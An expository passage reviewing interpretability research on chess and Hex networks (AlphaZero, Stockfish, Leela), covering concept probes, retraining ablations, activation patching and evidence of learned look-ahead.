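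They scored the probes on 30,000 positions not used in training. For number-valued concepts, the score is r², as in the Stockfish study. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. For example, a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and each saved stage of training. They plotted each concept's scores as a surface over training time and network depth, and called it a what-when-where plot. Every plot includes two controls, the raw input (layer zero) and a network with random parameters (training step zero). The raw input also served as the baseline for Stockfish's network. As a third control, they trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere.

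Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained AlphaZero-style players on small boards. In their 6×6 network, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate even before training, probably because the layers pass much of the input along unchanged. Without testing the untrained network, a researcher might have concluded that it learned these concepts through self-play.

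### What the plots show

For most of the concepts, the probes score poorly at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, then improve quickly. In the trained network, these scores rise over the first layers and level off, typically after layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that the later layers either select moves or compute something not on their list of concepts.

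Well into training, probes could predict many of the concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. The study's preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that the probes did badly on some pawn concepts. Several of Stockfish's terms also became harder to predict in deeper layers or after further training.

| Concept | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8's total score | Most accurately at layer 10 after a million steps |
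| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Improves all the way through the network |
| Stockfish 8's threats term | Improves during training, then declines as AlphaZero gets stronger |
| Stockfish 8's material term | Harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish 8's imbalance term | Readable from early layers but not from the last one |
| Random labels | Zero everywhere |

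The decline for threats may have occurred because AlphaZero's network lost information about threats, or because it learned to evaluate them better than Stockfish 8's term, which is a rough formula. A network that improves on the formula will stop matching it, so a probe cannot tell the two cases apart.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions where the probe made its largest errors on the total score. In 12 of them the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. They suggest that the difference comes from how the two engines search. Stockfish keeps searching until the captures are over, so its static evaluation can count a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the recapture. If so, the probe was wrong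 about Stockfish's score because the network had taken account of the next few moves. Twelve extreme cases are weak evidence, but they fit with the mate-threat concept, which also depends on a move that hasn't been played yet.

### The order in which concepts begin to matter

A network can contain a concept that has little to do with its judgement. To see which concepts go with AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the network's value output at each stage of training:

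v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The c's are the concepts, and tanh maps the sum to between −1 and +1, the range of the value output. They fitted the formula once with only the differences in piece counts and once with six of Stockfish's terms.

| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first receive weights that differ reliably from zero |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility do so too |
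| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of what it will learn about the importance of material |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves come to dominate the policy |
| From 32,000 | The weights of king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially |
| 128,000 | Piece values settle near the ones in chess books |

Almost all of this happens in the first eighth of the training run. The sixth term, imbalance, received a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon fell back to about zero. Probes also cannot detect imbalance in the last layer, although the early layers contain it, so it probably plays no direct part in the evaluation.

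Material probably comes first because the side with more pieces usually wins when both players move almost at random, so a material count predicts the result long before either player can conduct an attack. King safety can only help once opponents can exploit an exposed king. Hammersborg and Strümke saw a similar order over 100 rounds of self-play on a 4×5 board. They could detect material in the network first, threats to the queen from about round 30, and possible checkmates from about round 50. The order may therefore depend as much on the opponents' strength at each stage as on the difficulty of the concepts.

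Kramnik reached a similar account by watching games. Before he had seen the other results, he studied matches between versions of AlphaZero saved at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps, with 100 games planned for each pairing. The 32,000-step version won every game against the 16,000-step one, which often came out of exchanges with less material. The 64,000-step version beat its predecessor by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. Kramnik thought it judged king safety better, while the earlier version underrated its opponent's attacks and overrated its own. In the last pairing, he credited the 128,000-step version with a better sense of which attacks would succeed. It would accept a sacrifice, defend, and win with the extra material. (The published score, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, accounts for only 80 games.)

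His assessment is one expert's opinion, but it rests on play, so it does not share the weaknesses of the probes.

### Openings in AlphaZero and in human history

Opening moves give a second way to compare the machine with people, since databases hold centuries of human games. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over White's 20 possible first moves, and p(a) is the probability of move a. H would be 0 if everybody played the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 were equally common.

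The entropy of AlphaZero's policy for the first move fell from 4.32 bits at the start of training to 2.86 bits at the end, about as varied as a choice among seven equally likely moves. Human play, by contrast, became more varied over time. In the recorded games from 1400 to 1800, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares (1. e4), and the entropy was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to a choice among three or four equally likely moves.

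McGrath and colleagues point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because the historical databases record mostly good players and the shared knowledge of a community, while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a complete beginner. They also warn against reading much into its final preference for 1. d4, because the self-play games are fast and contain deliberate randomness.

The policy stayed close to uniform for the first 25,000 steps, then narrowed abruptly. Four of the 20 possible replies to 1. e4 (c5, c6, e5 and e6) had 20% of the probability at the start and 80% by 60,000 steps. This happened soon after material became important to the evaluation and while mobility was gaining weight. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the network needed those concepts to recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test the link, for example by delaying the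 learning of one of the concepts.

AlphaZero's opening preferences varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, where White plays the bishop to b5 on the third move, experts consider the replies 3…a6 and 3…Nf6 about equally good. The second, the Berlin defence, was thought slightly worse until Kramnik championed it. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random parameters. Two of the networks gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, and the other two gave 3…a6 probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%. A single run can therefore strongly favour one of two roughly equal moves, and a researcher who studied only one of these networks might have mistaken a chance result of training for a fact about chess.

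### Looking for concepts that nobody had named

Probes can only find concepts that a person has thought to program, so McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt at working without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This method approximates the activations as a sum of a limited number of patterns, called factors, each with a weight of zero or more. Because no factor can cancel another, each tends to behave like a separate part, and a person can look at which squares it is active on.

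A chess player could interpret several of the factors. Some of the preprint's examples track threats and the opponent's possible moves. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. Probe accuracy had also levelled off or declined in those layers, so neither method revealed much about the second half of the network.

Later work has better tools for identifying what a chess network has learned. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three chess players rated features that had been found automatically in a Leela network. They scored the features for consistency and complexity without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers also wrote explicit rules to check what the features respond to. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas beyond existing chess theory and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

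McGrath and colleagues describe their results as far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero, and they note that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation. They never changed a concept inside the network to see whether its moves would change, and later researchers have raised further doubts about what linear probes prove. Of the four senses of recovery, their results show decoding, and the value formula adds some indirect evidence of use.

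### Hex: the search gets there first

Because McGrath and colleagues left out the tree search, they could not tell whether an idea appeared first in the search or in the network. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, compared the two in Hex, a game where players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and White from left to right. They studied an AlphaZero-style player with an eight-layer network that another researcher had trained for the 9×9 board. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program.

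Hex players have named many useful patterns. The simplest is the bridge, in which two black cells do not touch but share two empty neighbours. If White fills one, Black can fill the other to connect the two cells. Lovering and colleagues chose nine such concepts. Seven concern connecting or blocking, and two concern cells not worth filling because they can no longer affect the result.

Researchers trained probes for each concept and scrambled the boards as a control. The scrambling always moved a given cell to the same new place, which preserved the information on the board but destroyed the geometry of Hex. A concept's score is the accuracy on real boards minus the accuracy on scrambled ones.

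Lovering and colleagues also tested play directly. For the bridge, they built 100 boards on which White has just intruded and Black can win only by filling the other cell. They ran the test on the policy alone and on the full search, at about 20 points during training.

The search began to pass the tests before the policy did, and play also began to improve before the probe results did. By the end of training, the player could use all seven of the connecting and blocking concepts to win. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts and the network learns them later. The value output might instead have picked up the patterns first, since it also learns from game results.

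The word "discovers" could mislead. On these boards the game is nearly over, so a search can find the right reply by trying the moves and seeing who wins, without any general notion of a bridge. The comparison with the probes is also loose, because a 5% gain in winning tests and a 5% gain in probe accuracy are different quantities. The comparison between search and policy is firmer, since both were tested on the same boards.

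### How a search result becomes a judgement

The training cycle that AlphaZero and Leela share explains why we should expect this order. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which developed a similar method on Hex, calls the tree search the expert and the network its apprentice.

When White intrudes on Black's bridge, the search finds only one reply that doesn't lose, so training raises that reply's probability. The same happens on thousands of other boards, with the bridge in different places and other pieces around it. The network has far too few parameters to store each case, and one pattern that covers them all reduces the training loss on every one. Once the network has learned that pattern, the policy suggests the right reply immediately, and the search can use its visits on something harder.

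This would also explain how AlphaZero's chess network learned to evaluate exchanges. A search that includes the recapture shows that the queen is lost, and the network learns to give a similar evaluation before the recapture happens. But the network learns only what its training targets reward. The Hex player still filled useless cells in about 25% of the tests for this behavior. Its training rewarded all wins equally, regardless of length, so a wasted move carried no penalty once the game was decided. Training only on results therefore does little to discourage such moves, which human players learn to avoid.

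Lovering and colleagues found that probes detected the bridge pattern best in the final layers when it was about to decide the game, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later. Perhaps an immediate win feeds straight into the choice of move, or perhaps recognising one requires information from the whole board, which takes more layers to collect. The researchers tested neither explanation and did not intervene on the network.

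### How the results have held up

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's parameters, so outside researchers could not check the original networks. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated part of the study on public Leela networks with almost the same design. They tested eight concepts and a random control at 12 stages of training, and their plots closely resembled the originals. Probes could detect check first, then threats to either queen, and concepts about pawns were clearest in the earlier layers. This is good evidence that the findings do not depend on DeepMind's own training run, but the replication covers only a small part of the original list of concepts and is subject to the same limits of probing.

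One exception comes from their earlier work on small boards. The 4×5 player drew almost every game against itself, which is the correct result on that board, yet probes could barely detect from its activations whether it was in check. A network can evidently play very well even when a concept that every beginner learns is hard to detect in its activations.

The claims about layers have needed more qualification. In the 15-layer Leela transformer that Sandmann and colleagues studied, preferences for Stockfish's concepts swing widely in the early layers and then hold steady from layer 6 to layer 10, which roughly matches the levelling-off in AlphaZero. But *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) shows that the location of a computation can shift within a single network. Maia-3, an eight-layer network that predicts human moves, takes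 a player's Elo rating as an input. Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured the effect on a move's score, and averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these effects. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with every parameter unchanged, increased this average depth by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by about half a layer for forks by other pieces. It increased even for quiet moves and blunders. AlphaZero has no rating input, but the result is a reason not to assume that a concept's depth in a what-when-where plot is fixed.

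## Does a concept that can be read from a network affect how it plays?

Researchers used probes to find most of the human concepts identified in AlphaZero and several of those identified in Stockfish. But they train a probe after the network is finished, and it doesn't change the network's moves, so a concept can be readable without affecting play. For example, a chess network's input always contains enough information to determine whether exactly five pawns stand on dark squares, but this hardly matters to either player.

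Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can read a concept from a language network even when the concept is no help in the network's task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only past-tense sentences in training, so tense could not help with any answer. Probes could still tell past from present about 80% of the time, roughly as often as in networks trained on mixed sentences. Much of the information came from the word vectors, lists of numbers that represent each word and are learned in earlier training. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

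### Weak probes and strong probes

The AlphaZero study used sparse linear probes because they have little capacity to compute a concept themselves. A small neural network is a stronger probe, but its success is harder to interpret because it may have computed the concept itself. In the extreme case, Stockfish used as a probe would "read" the best move from a bare list of pieces, although the list contains no chess knowledge.

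*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends two safeguards. Researchers can train the same probe on random labels, as the AlphaZero study did, and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real ones. They can also use the simplest probe that works.

Simple probes can fail in the opposite way, by missing information that is there. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) showed this in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. The input was a chess position written as 768 ones and zeros, one for each combination of piece type, colour and square. The narrow layer had only 32 numbers, yet the trained autoencoder rebuilt its input with 99.7% accuracy. Everything in the rebuilt board must have passed through those 32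 numbers, so the researchers knew roughly what a good probe should find there.

During training, they probed for two facts: whether White has a queen and whether that queen is on its starting square. For both, the linear probe's accuracy at the narrow layer levelled off and then fell, while accuracy on the rebuilt board was still rising or had already reached 100%. The information was passing through the narrow layer, but in a form that no weighted sum could read well. A small neural probe followed the true trend much better.

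Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that the test is artificial, because a network doesn't need to rebuild the board to play chess. But the test suggests another reason why some of Stockfish's concepts became harder to read in AlphaZero. The network may have kept the information but encoded it differently.

### Hiding a concept from Stockfish

Researchers can measure a concept's importance without a probe by having a network that has learned it play one that has not. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a Stockfish 15.1 network from scratch on positions generated by Leela. They then trained six more, each time skipping every position that showed one concept, a different one for each network. For the bishop pair, they skipped positions where only one player had two bishops, so the network saw bishop pairs only when both players had one.

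For every concept, the skipped positions made up less than 14% of the data. The training program replaced them with others, so all the networks trained on the same number of positions. Each network took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card, according to Pálsson's thesis. Each altered network then played 9,000 games against the normal one, 3,000 at each search depth of 14, 15 and 16.

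| Concept hidden in training | Positions skipped | Score against the normal network | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one player has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | Only one player has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | Only one player has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | Only one player has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each player has one bishop, on different colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
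| Dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson included the dark-square pawns because they expected them to be irrelevant, and the loss was too small to distinguish from zero. The rook pair and the knight pair were too close to each other to rank.

To check that each network had not learned the concept withheld from it, they estimated its piece values with a linear approximation, as in their earlier study of Stockfish. The network that never saw a queen advantage valued the queen at about half a pawn less. The one without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, and the one without the knight pair overvalued the second knight, apparently because the normal network had learned to give the second knight a lower value. The Elo loss therefore measures how useful it is to learn about a concept, not how much the concept helps the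 player who has it. Opposite-coloured bishops, for example, favour neither side but make many endgames harder to win.

### Equal accuracy, unequal importance

Pálsson and Björnsson probed the normal network after its second layer, using a million positions from Lichess games. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. Accuracy was highest for queen advantage and lowest for the dark-square pawns, as one would hope. But it was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as hiding the knight pair. The probe results alone would not have shown that the bishop pair mattered more.

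They also probed each altered network for the concept that was absent from its training. Probe accuracy dropped noticeably for queen advantage and the bishop pair, but stayed about the same for the less important concepts. The altered networks still received every piece as input, so a probe could often detect the concept even though nothing in training had encouraged the network to represent it.

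This suggests that a better measure of importance is how much a probe's accuracy drops when the concept is hidden in training. The next table shows the correlation between each of three measures and the Elo losses. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Probe | Accuracy on the normal network | Drop after retraining | Gain over an untrained network |
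|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not help here, perhaps because training can make concepts of very different importance easier to read.

Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo loss from the other five. Predictions based on the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 Elo on average, barely better than the 10.2 from ignoring the probes and guessing the average loss of the other five concepts. Predictions based on the neural probe's drop after retraining were off by only 3.7.

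That measure requires a retrained network, but anyone who has one can play it against the normal network and measure the Elo loss directly. The drop is more useful in fields where two networks cannot compete, though it still requires retraining.

### Six overlapping concepts

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six concepts. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the linear probe's correlation of 0.69 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96, and the interval for the correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The data therefore don't show that a neural probe's accuracy (correlation 0.73) is a better guide than a linear probe's, or even that the true correlation for either probe is above zero. The comparison between the bishop pair and the knight pair is stronger evidence, because it uses 18,000 games and the gap of 11.7 Elo is well outside the margins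 of error.

Even these two concepts are hard to separate. Suppose White trades a knight for a bishop early in the game. White then has the only bishop pair and Black has the only knight pair, so both altered networks would have missed this position. Part of the 10 Elo lost without the knight pair may therefore be lost knowledge about bishops. The overlap may also help explain the similar probe accuracies, since a probe that detects one imbalance will often be right about the other. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same problem in image networks, where a probe can score well by learning features that merely accompany the concept.

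The rook pair raises a different doubt. Hiding it lowered the network's rating by 11.7 Elo but barely changed the value of the second rook, so the network must have lost something that the piece values do not measure. It might be knowledge of how two rooks work together, or of something else that was common in the skipped positions. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that they may have accidentally removed valuable related concepts.

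Two other factors could affect the Elo losses. The first is how often a concept comes up in play, which a probe's accuracy does not reflect. A network loses more by misjudging a common situation than a rare one. The second is chance in training. The study appears to use one retrained network per concept, and two networks can differ in strength just because they started from different random parameters. The margins in the table probably account only for chance in the game results.

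Retraining also changes the whole network. A network trained without positions containing a queen advantage may represent the rest of what it learned differently. Its weaker play therefore shows that learning the concept helps, but not which activations carry the concept in the normal network or whether that network uses the ones a probe finds.

### What linear probes can still support

A high score from a linear probe still shows that the information is easy to read from the network. But given this study's results, researchers should not use probe scores to rank concepts by importance, or treat a low score as evidence that the network lacks the information. These limits also apply to the earlier probe results, including the low scores for king safety in Stockfish and the order in which concepts became readable in AlphaZero.

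Probes are still worth using because they are quick to run. A researcher can test a hundred concepts at every layer, then choose a few for slower experiments. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. They also point to cases where the only aim is detection. In one experiment, a simple linear detector identified when a language model's hidden harmful behaviour had been triggered, and it did not matter whether the model used the same signal.

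### Changing the activations instead

Researchers can test whether a finished network uses a concept by removing the concept from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed such a test in *Amnesic Probing*. They first train a linear probe, whose weights *w* form a direction in the activations *h*, and then subtract the part of *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

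If a layer has two activations, h = (5, 2), a probe with weights w = (1, 1) gives a reading of 5 + 2 = 7. Dividing 7 by ‖w‖², which is 2, gives 3.5. Subtracting 3.5w from h leaves activations of (1.5, −1.5) and a reading of 0. A new probe may still find the concept along another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear probe can. If the network's output then gets worse, the removed information probably mattered. Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model, and found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for the task.

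*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes two problems with removing a concept: the removal may be incomplete, and it may damage related properties. In a chess network, removing "White has the bishop pair" might leave traces that later layers can use, which would make the concept look less important than it is. It might also remove some of the material count, which would make the concept look more important than it is. The network may also have a copy of the information elsewhere, so unchanged play does not prove that the concept is unused.

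Activation patching avoids some of this because the network itself produced the activations that the researcher copies in. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) compared patching with probing in a language network that judges how two sentences are related. Probes found information about one such relation almost everywhere the researchers looked, but patching had the predicted effect only in some places.

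More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested which parts of a single probe a model uses. It took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma, a language model from Google, and split it into features. The features that weighed most in the probe had only about 12% overlap with those that most affected the model's answer. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

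These methods suit Leela especially well. Its parameters are public, and a researcher can run the same position with and without a single internal change, so any difference in the chosen move must come from that change. Retraining a network of that size without one concept would take far longer than the 12 hours it took for Stockfish's network. The researcher still has to check that an arbitrary change of the same size wouldn't have the same effect, so when Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's network away from safe moves, they repeated the experiment with 50 random directions for comparison.

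## Does Leela's network look ahead, or does it only recognise patterns?

A network can play strong chess without a separate search algorithm. Monroe and colleagues tested Leela-CF, a Leela network with 191 million parameters, by running it on the current position and playing the move it gave the highest probability. It reached 2374 Elo in a tournament of searchless players and solved 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles. In the same tests, a 270-million-parameter model trained by Anian Ruoss and colleagues on Stockfish's evaluations reached 2299 Elo and solved 94.2%. That model runs once for every legal move and picks the one it scores highest, but it does not play out the opponent's replies.

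People and conventional engines solve such puzzles by working through future moves. We can't tell from Leela's training whether its network does the same within a single pass or relies on patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network's internals to find out.

Jenner and colleagues claim to have found look-ahead in Leela's network, meaning that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one. Internal search also requires the network to compare several lines of play. In a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network", Jenner gives an example of look-ahead without internal search. A network could follow a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on some safe move without examining where that move leads.

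### A knight sacrifice and a rook mate

In one of the study's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent the rook on h4 before White moves the knight.

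Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and ran them through a much smaller Leela network with 390,000 parameters. If the small network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, they dropped the puzzle as too easy. They also dropped puzzles where the full network gave any of these moves less than 50%, because they needed to know which line to look for. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, since nobody could predict the third move if it depended on an uncertain reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

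Jenner and colleagues also had to choose the altered positions for activation patching with care. If the change puts an enemy pawn where it can capture on the first move's square, any network will react, and the experiment will show only that the network can see captures. They therefore used the small network again:

1. They generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving some other piece to an empty square.
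2. They kept those that cut the full network's probability for the solution to below 10% but lowered the small network's log-odds for it by no more than 0.2.
3. They discarded changes that made the position much better for the solver, since these often just created a stronger move elsewhere.
4. From the rest, they took the one that changed the small network's preferences least.

The surviving changes affect abilities that the large network has and the small one lacks. Look-ahead is therefore a good candidate for what the patching detects, but the large network could simply recognise more patterns.

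Leela's network normally receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but an altered position has no real history. Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further to work without this history, and found that it played as well as before.

### The square where the rook will land

The altered version of the g6 puzzle differs on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In an early layer, patching h6 lowered the odds of the correct move the most. Patching h4 had a large effect in the middle layers, and patching g6 had the largest effect in the late layers.

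Two of these effects follow from the network's design. At the start, h6 is the only square whose information differs between the two runs. At the end, the policy computes a move's score from its starting and destination squares, so g6 has to matter. The design does not require h4 to matter in between.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues also measured the largest effect from any of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, which averaged 0.55.

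The squares of the opponent's reply mattered much less. Jenner and colleagues do not know why, but they point out that replies in these puzzles are usually obvious. They also suggest that hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the first move look worse, so the network would still choose it.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If h4 holds information about the rook move, some part of the network must move it to g6, where it can affect the first move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the strongest of this head's 4,096 connections was the one that can carry information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

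The ablation experiment described earlier set this connection to zero. That lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles; a drop of 1.5 would take a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. This connection is only one of about 1.5 million attention weights the network computes for each position. Still, in most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the only route.

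Other heads may help compute what the third move achieves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could identify the squares it attacks from there.

To test this, they blocked the information leaving the third move's destination, but only in attention heads that matched the type of piece making that move. They left open the connection back to the piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move. They used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other piece types or a random square had little effect.

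The controls show that the damage depends on the right piece type and on a square the piece has not yet reached. This partly answers the objection that these heads do many other jobs, since a network needs to know what a rook attacks whether or not it looks ahead.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to name the third move's destination. It gives every square y a score:

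score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

Here h(y) is the list of 768 activations at square y, and h(t) is the list at the first move's destination. U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list to 32 numbers, and c is a learned constant. The formula scores a pair of squares the way an attention head does, because L12H12 had suggested that the information might be available in that form.

After layer 12, the probe picked the right square in 92% of the puzzles it had not trained on. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so the board alone contains some clues, but the network's training accounts for most of the probe's accuracy.

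The probe result is strong evidence that the information can be decoded from the network's activations, but weak evidence that the network uses it. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often damages play, but that random changes do similar damage. The team also had no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe made the network switch to a chosen alternative. The argument that the network uses the information therefore rests on the patching and attention-head results, which Jenner acknowledged need more interpretation before they count as look-ahead.

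### How much depends on the choice of puzzles

The filter favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% in the original set. Jenner and colleagues found much weaker effects in the other 17% of the selected puzzles. There, the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 connections combined, so the head may do a different job in those puzzles. The clearest evidence that information moves back from the third move to the first therefore comes from one kind of tactic.

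They also used only puzzles that the network solves. This was reasonable, since it is unclear which wrong line to look for when the network fails, but it left open whether the signals appear only when the network is right. Sandmann and colleagues tested this on 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer prefers the solution and the final output rejects it. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect. In 61.6% of these puzzles, removing the single connection in L12H12 had more effect than removing all the others. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

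So the signals do not depend on a correct final answer. But the test does not remove the bias towards sacrifices, because 87.3% of the puzzles the network failed involve one. Sandmann and colleagues also required the network to find the rest of the solution after being given the first move, so the results provide little evidence about puzzles it cannot solve even with that help.

The evidence has a larger gap for ordinary positions. Jenner reported in the comments under the LessWrong post that, in informal checks, the mechanisms were much less common in random positions. Much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in such positions, which add up over a game. Even some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that simpler knowledge often settles the choice first. An experiment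 that measures only the final move can't distinguish this from a lack of look-ahead.

### Longer lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of the line, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. Cruz used the same roughly 22,000 puzzles for the shorter lines and collected another 2,200 with solutions exactly seven moves long.

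To compare puzzles of the same kind, Cruz labelled each one by the squares its moves land on. The first square is 1, and each new square gets the next number. The g6 puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere. In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

The labels revealed large differences. Patching the third move's destination had the strongest effect in 112 puzzles, less in 123 and least in 122, where the solver recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. The fifth move followed the same order:

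| Pattern | What happens before and on the fifth move | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the third move, and the solver then plays elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | The third, fourth and fifth moves all land on new squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The solver captures the piece that made the fourth move | Hardly any |

L12H12 often behaved similarly at different depths. In puzzles of type 11223, it carried information from the fifth move's square straight to the first. This suggests that the network has a mechanism for "they capture, then I play elsewhere" and can also apply it later in a line. This similarity would be hard to explain if the network had memorised each combination separately. But Cruz's rule had exceptions. In puzzles of type 12334, for example, the head mainly carried information from the third move,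 although the rule predicted the fifth.

Other heads mattered in other situations. L12H12 had more effect when the line ended in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, had more effect when it did not. No single head had a strong effect in puzzles of type 122 or 123. Jenner and colleagues may have found one of several specialised mechanisms, and the easiest one to see.

Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting the move it is about to make. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching its square had a small effect and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move is better, at least in the patterns where the effect is strong.

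The role of the opponent's moves is still unclear. Probes predicted these moves from the network's activations with high accuracy, but patching their squares had little direct effect in any group. The network may use the information in a way that patching one square at a time does not reveal.

### Does the network compare different lines?

Cruz also tested for something closer to search, using puzzles where the network assigns a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, A and B. It also had to assign at least 70% to each of the second and third moves in both lines. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and Cruz excluded checkmates because the network seems to treat them differently. Of more than four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

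Patching the third move's square in line B often raised the odds of first move A, and vice versa. Attention head L12H12 carried information back along each line, with little passing between the two. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also reports that the network processes moves in parallel.

Part of the result follows from arithmetic. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the others. Suppose moves A and B have 45% each and the remaining moves share 10%. If patching cuts B's weight to a third of its original value, A rises to 64% even though the network's score for A hasn't changed. The experiment supports the claim that the network works out a follow-up for both moves, but the two calculations may affect each other only in the last step, when scores become probabilities.

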